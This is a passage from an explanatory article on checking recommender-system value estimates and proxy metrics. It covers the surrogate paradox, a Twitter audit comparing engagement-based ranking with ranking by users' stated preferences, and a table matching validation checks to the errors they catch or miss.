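The fragility rates were 13% for advertising and 68% for video, which suggests that averages hide more in recommendation than in advertising. But Amudala compares each group's proxy with the outcome for everyone, so a group in which both the proxy and the outcome fell would count as fragile even though the proxy moved in the same direction as the outcome. He also does not correct for the number of groups, so some of the reversals may be noise.

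Amudala cites a stronger test at Netflix, which used 200 real experiments to compare predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days. The predictions agreed with the later results 95% of the time, but those results justified only 79% of the launches recommended from the predictions.

A metric's good record in past experiments can't rule out the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves the metric but harms the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, if every past experiment improved the articles, the number of articles people read may have predicted retention correctly each time, but the prediction could still be wrong in the first experiment that changes the headlines.

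### An audit from outside the company

Milli later led a study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, that asked people directly about what Twitter's home feed chose for them. The notification study had not checked its value estimate this way. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

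Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. One question about each tweet was whether they wanted to see others like it on Twitter. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

People barely preferred the algorithm's tweets, which averaged 0.526, to the most recent ones, which averaged 0.507. For political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.519 to 0.465. Yet Twitter's experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so a company that judged it by time spent would have thought it a clear success.

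The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. In a variant, they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the author's political opponents. The table shows how each ranking differs from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking | Ranking by stated preference | Stated preference, less hostile tweets win ties |
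|---|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |

The rise in the last row was inevitable because the researchers sorted the tweets by the same answers. A real recommender would have to predict those answers and would do worse. The other rows are more informative. Ranking by stated preference removed most of the anger and hostility that engagement ranking added, but left slightly more than in the most recent tweets. The variant reduced both further without showing people tweets they wanted less. It could do this because a question with three answers produces many ties.

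Stated preference has its own drawbacks as a target, because some of what readers asked for was not to hear from people who disagree with them. Ranking by stated preference made the feed less partisan, mainly by showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. The feed also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* acknowledges several limits of its audit. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and rating about 20 tweets in half an hour may have tired them. The stated-preference ranking could choose only from those tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected. The study also looked only at single moments, so it can't show how creators or readers would respond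 if Twitter adopted the stated-preference ranking.

### Matching checks to errors

No single check catches every way a value estimate can be wrong, and several miss the same errors. For instance, a survey before launch and a second anchor can both miss regret that users don't feel until the next day.

| Check | Error it can detect | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Survey about items people ignored | Value that leaves no trace in the recorded behaviours | Kinds of value that the question leaves out |
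| Interviews about why people pressed the anchor | An anchor that people press for unrelated reasons | Motives that people don't notice or won't admit |
| Internal structure, repeated fits and different time windows | Impossible estimates, noise and dependence on arbitrary choices | A consistent estimate of the wrong thing |
| Comparison with survey answers | An estimate that doesn't predict what people say they value | Mistakes that the survey and the estimate share |
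| Second anchor | A bias that affects the two anchors differently | A bias that affects both in the same way |
| Comparison between groups | Behaviours that mean different things for different users or items | Differences between groups that nobody thought to compare |
| Changed inputs | Results that depend heavily on a guess | Which guess is right, and errors in assumptions left unchanged |
| New surveys under the new ranking | A ranking that favours items whose scores are too high | Slow effects, and the opinions of people who don't answer |
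| Long-term holdout | Harm to users that builds up over months | Harm that also reaches the holdout, such as changes in what creators post |
| Proxy tested against past experiments | A proxy that has often pointed the wrong way | A new kind of change that affects the outcome by another route |
| Outside audit of stated preferences | A gap between what the system shows and what people say they want | Long-term effects, and harm from giving people what they ask for |
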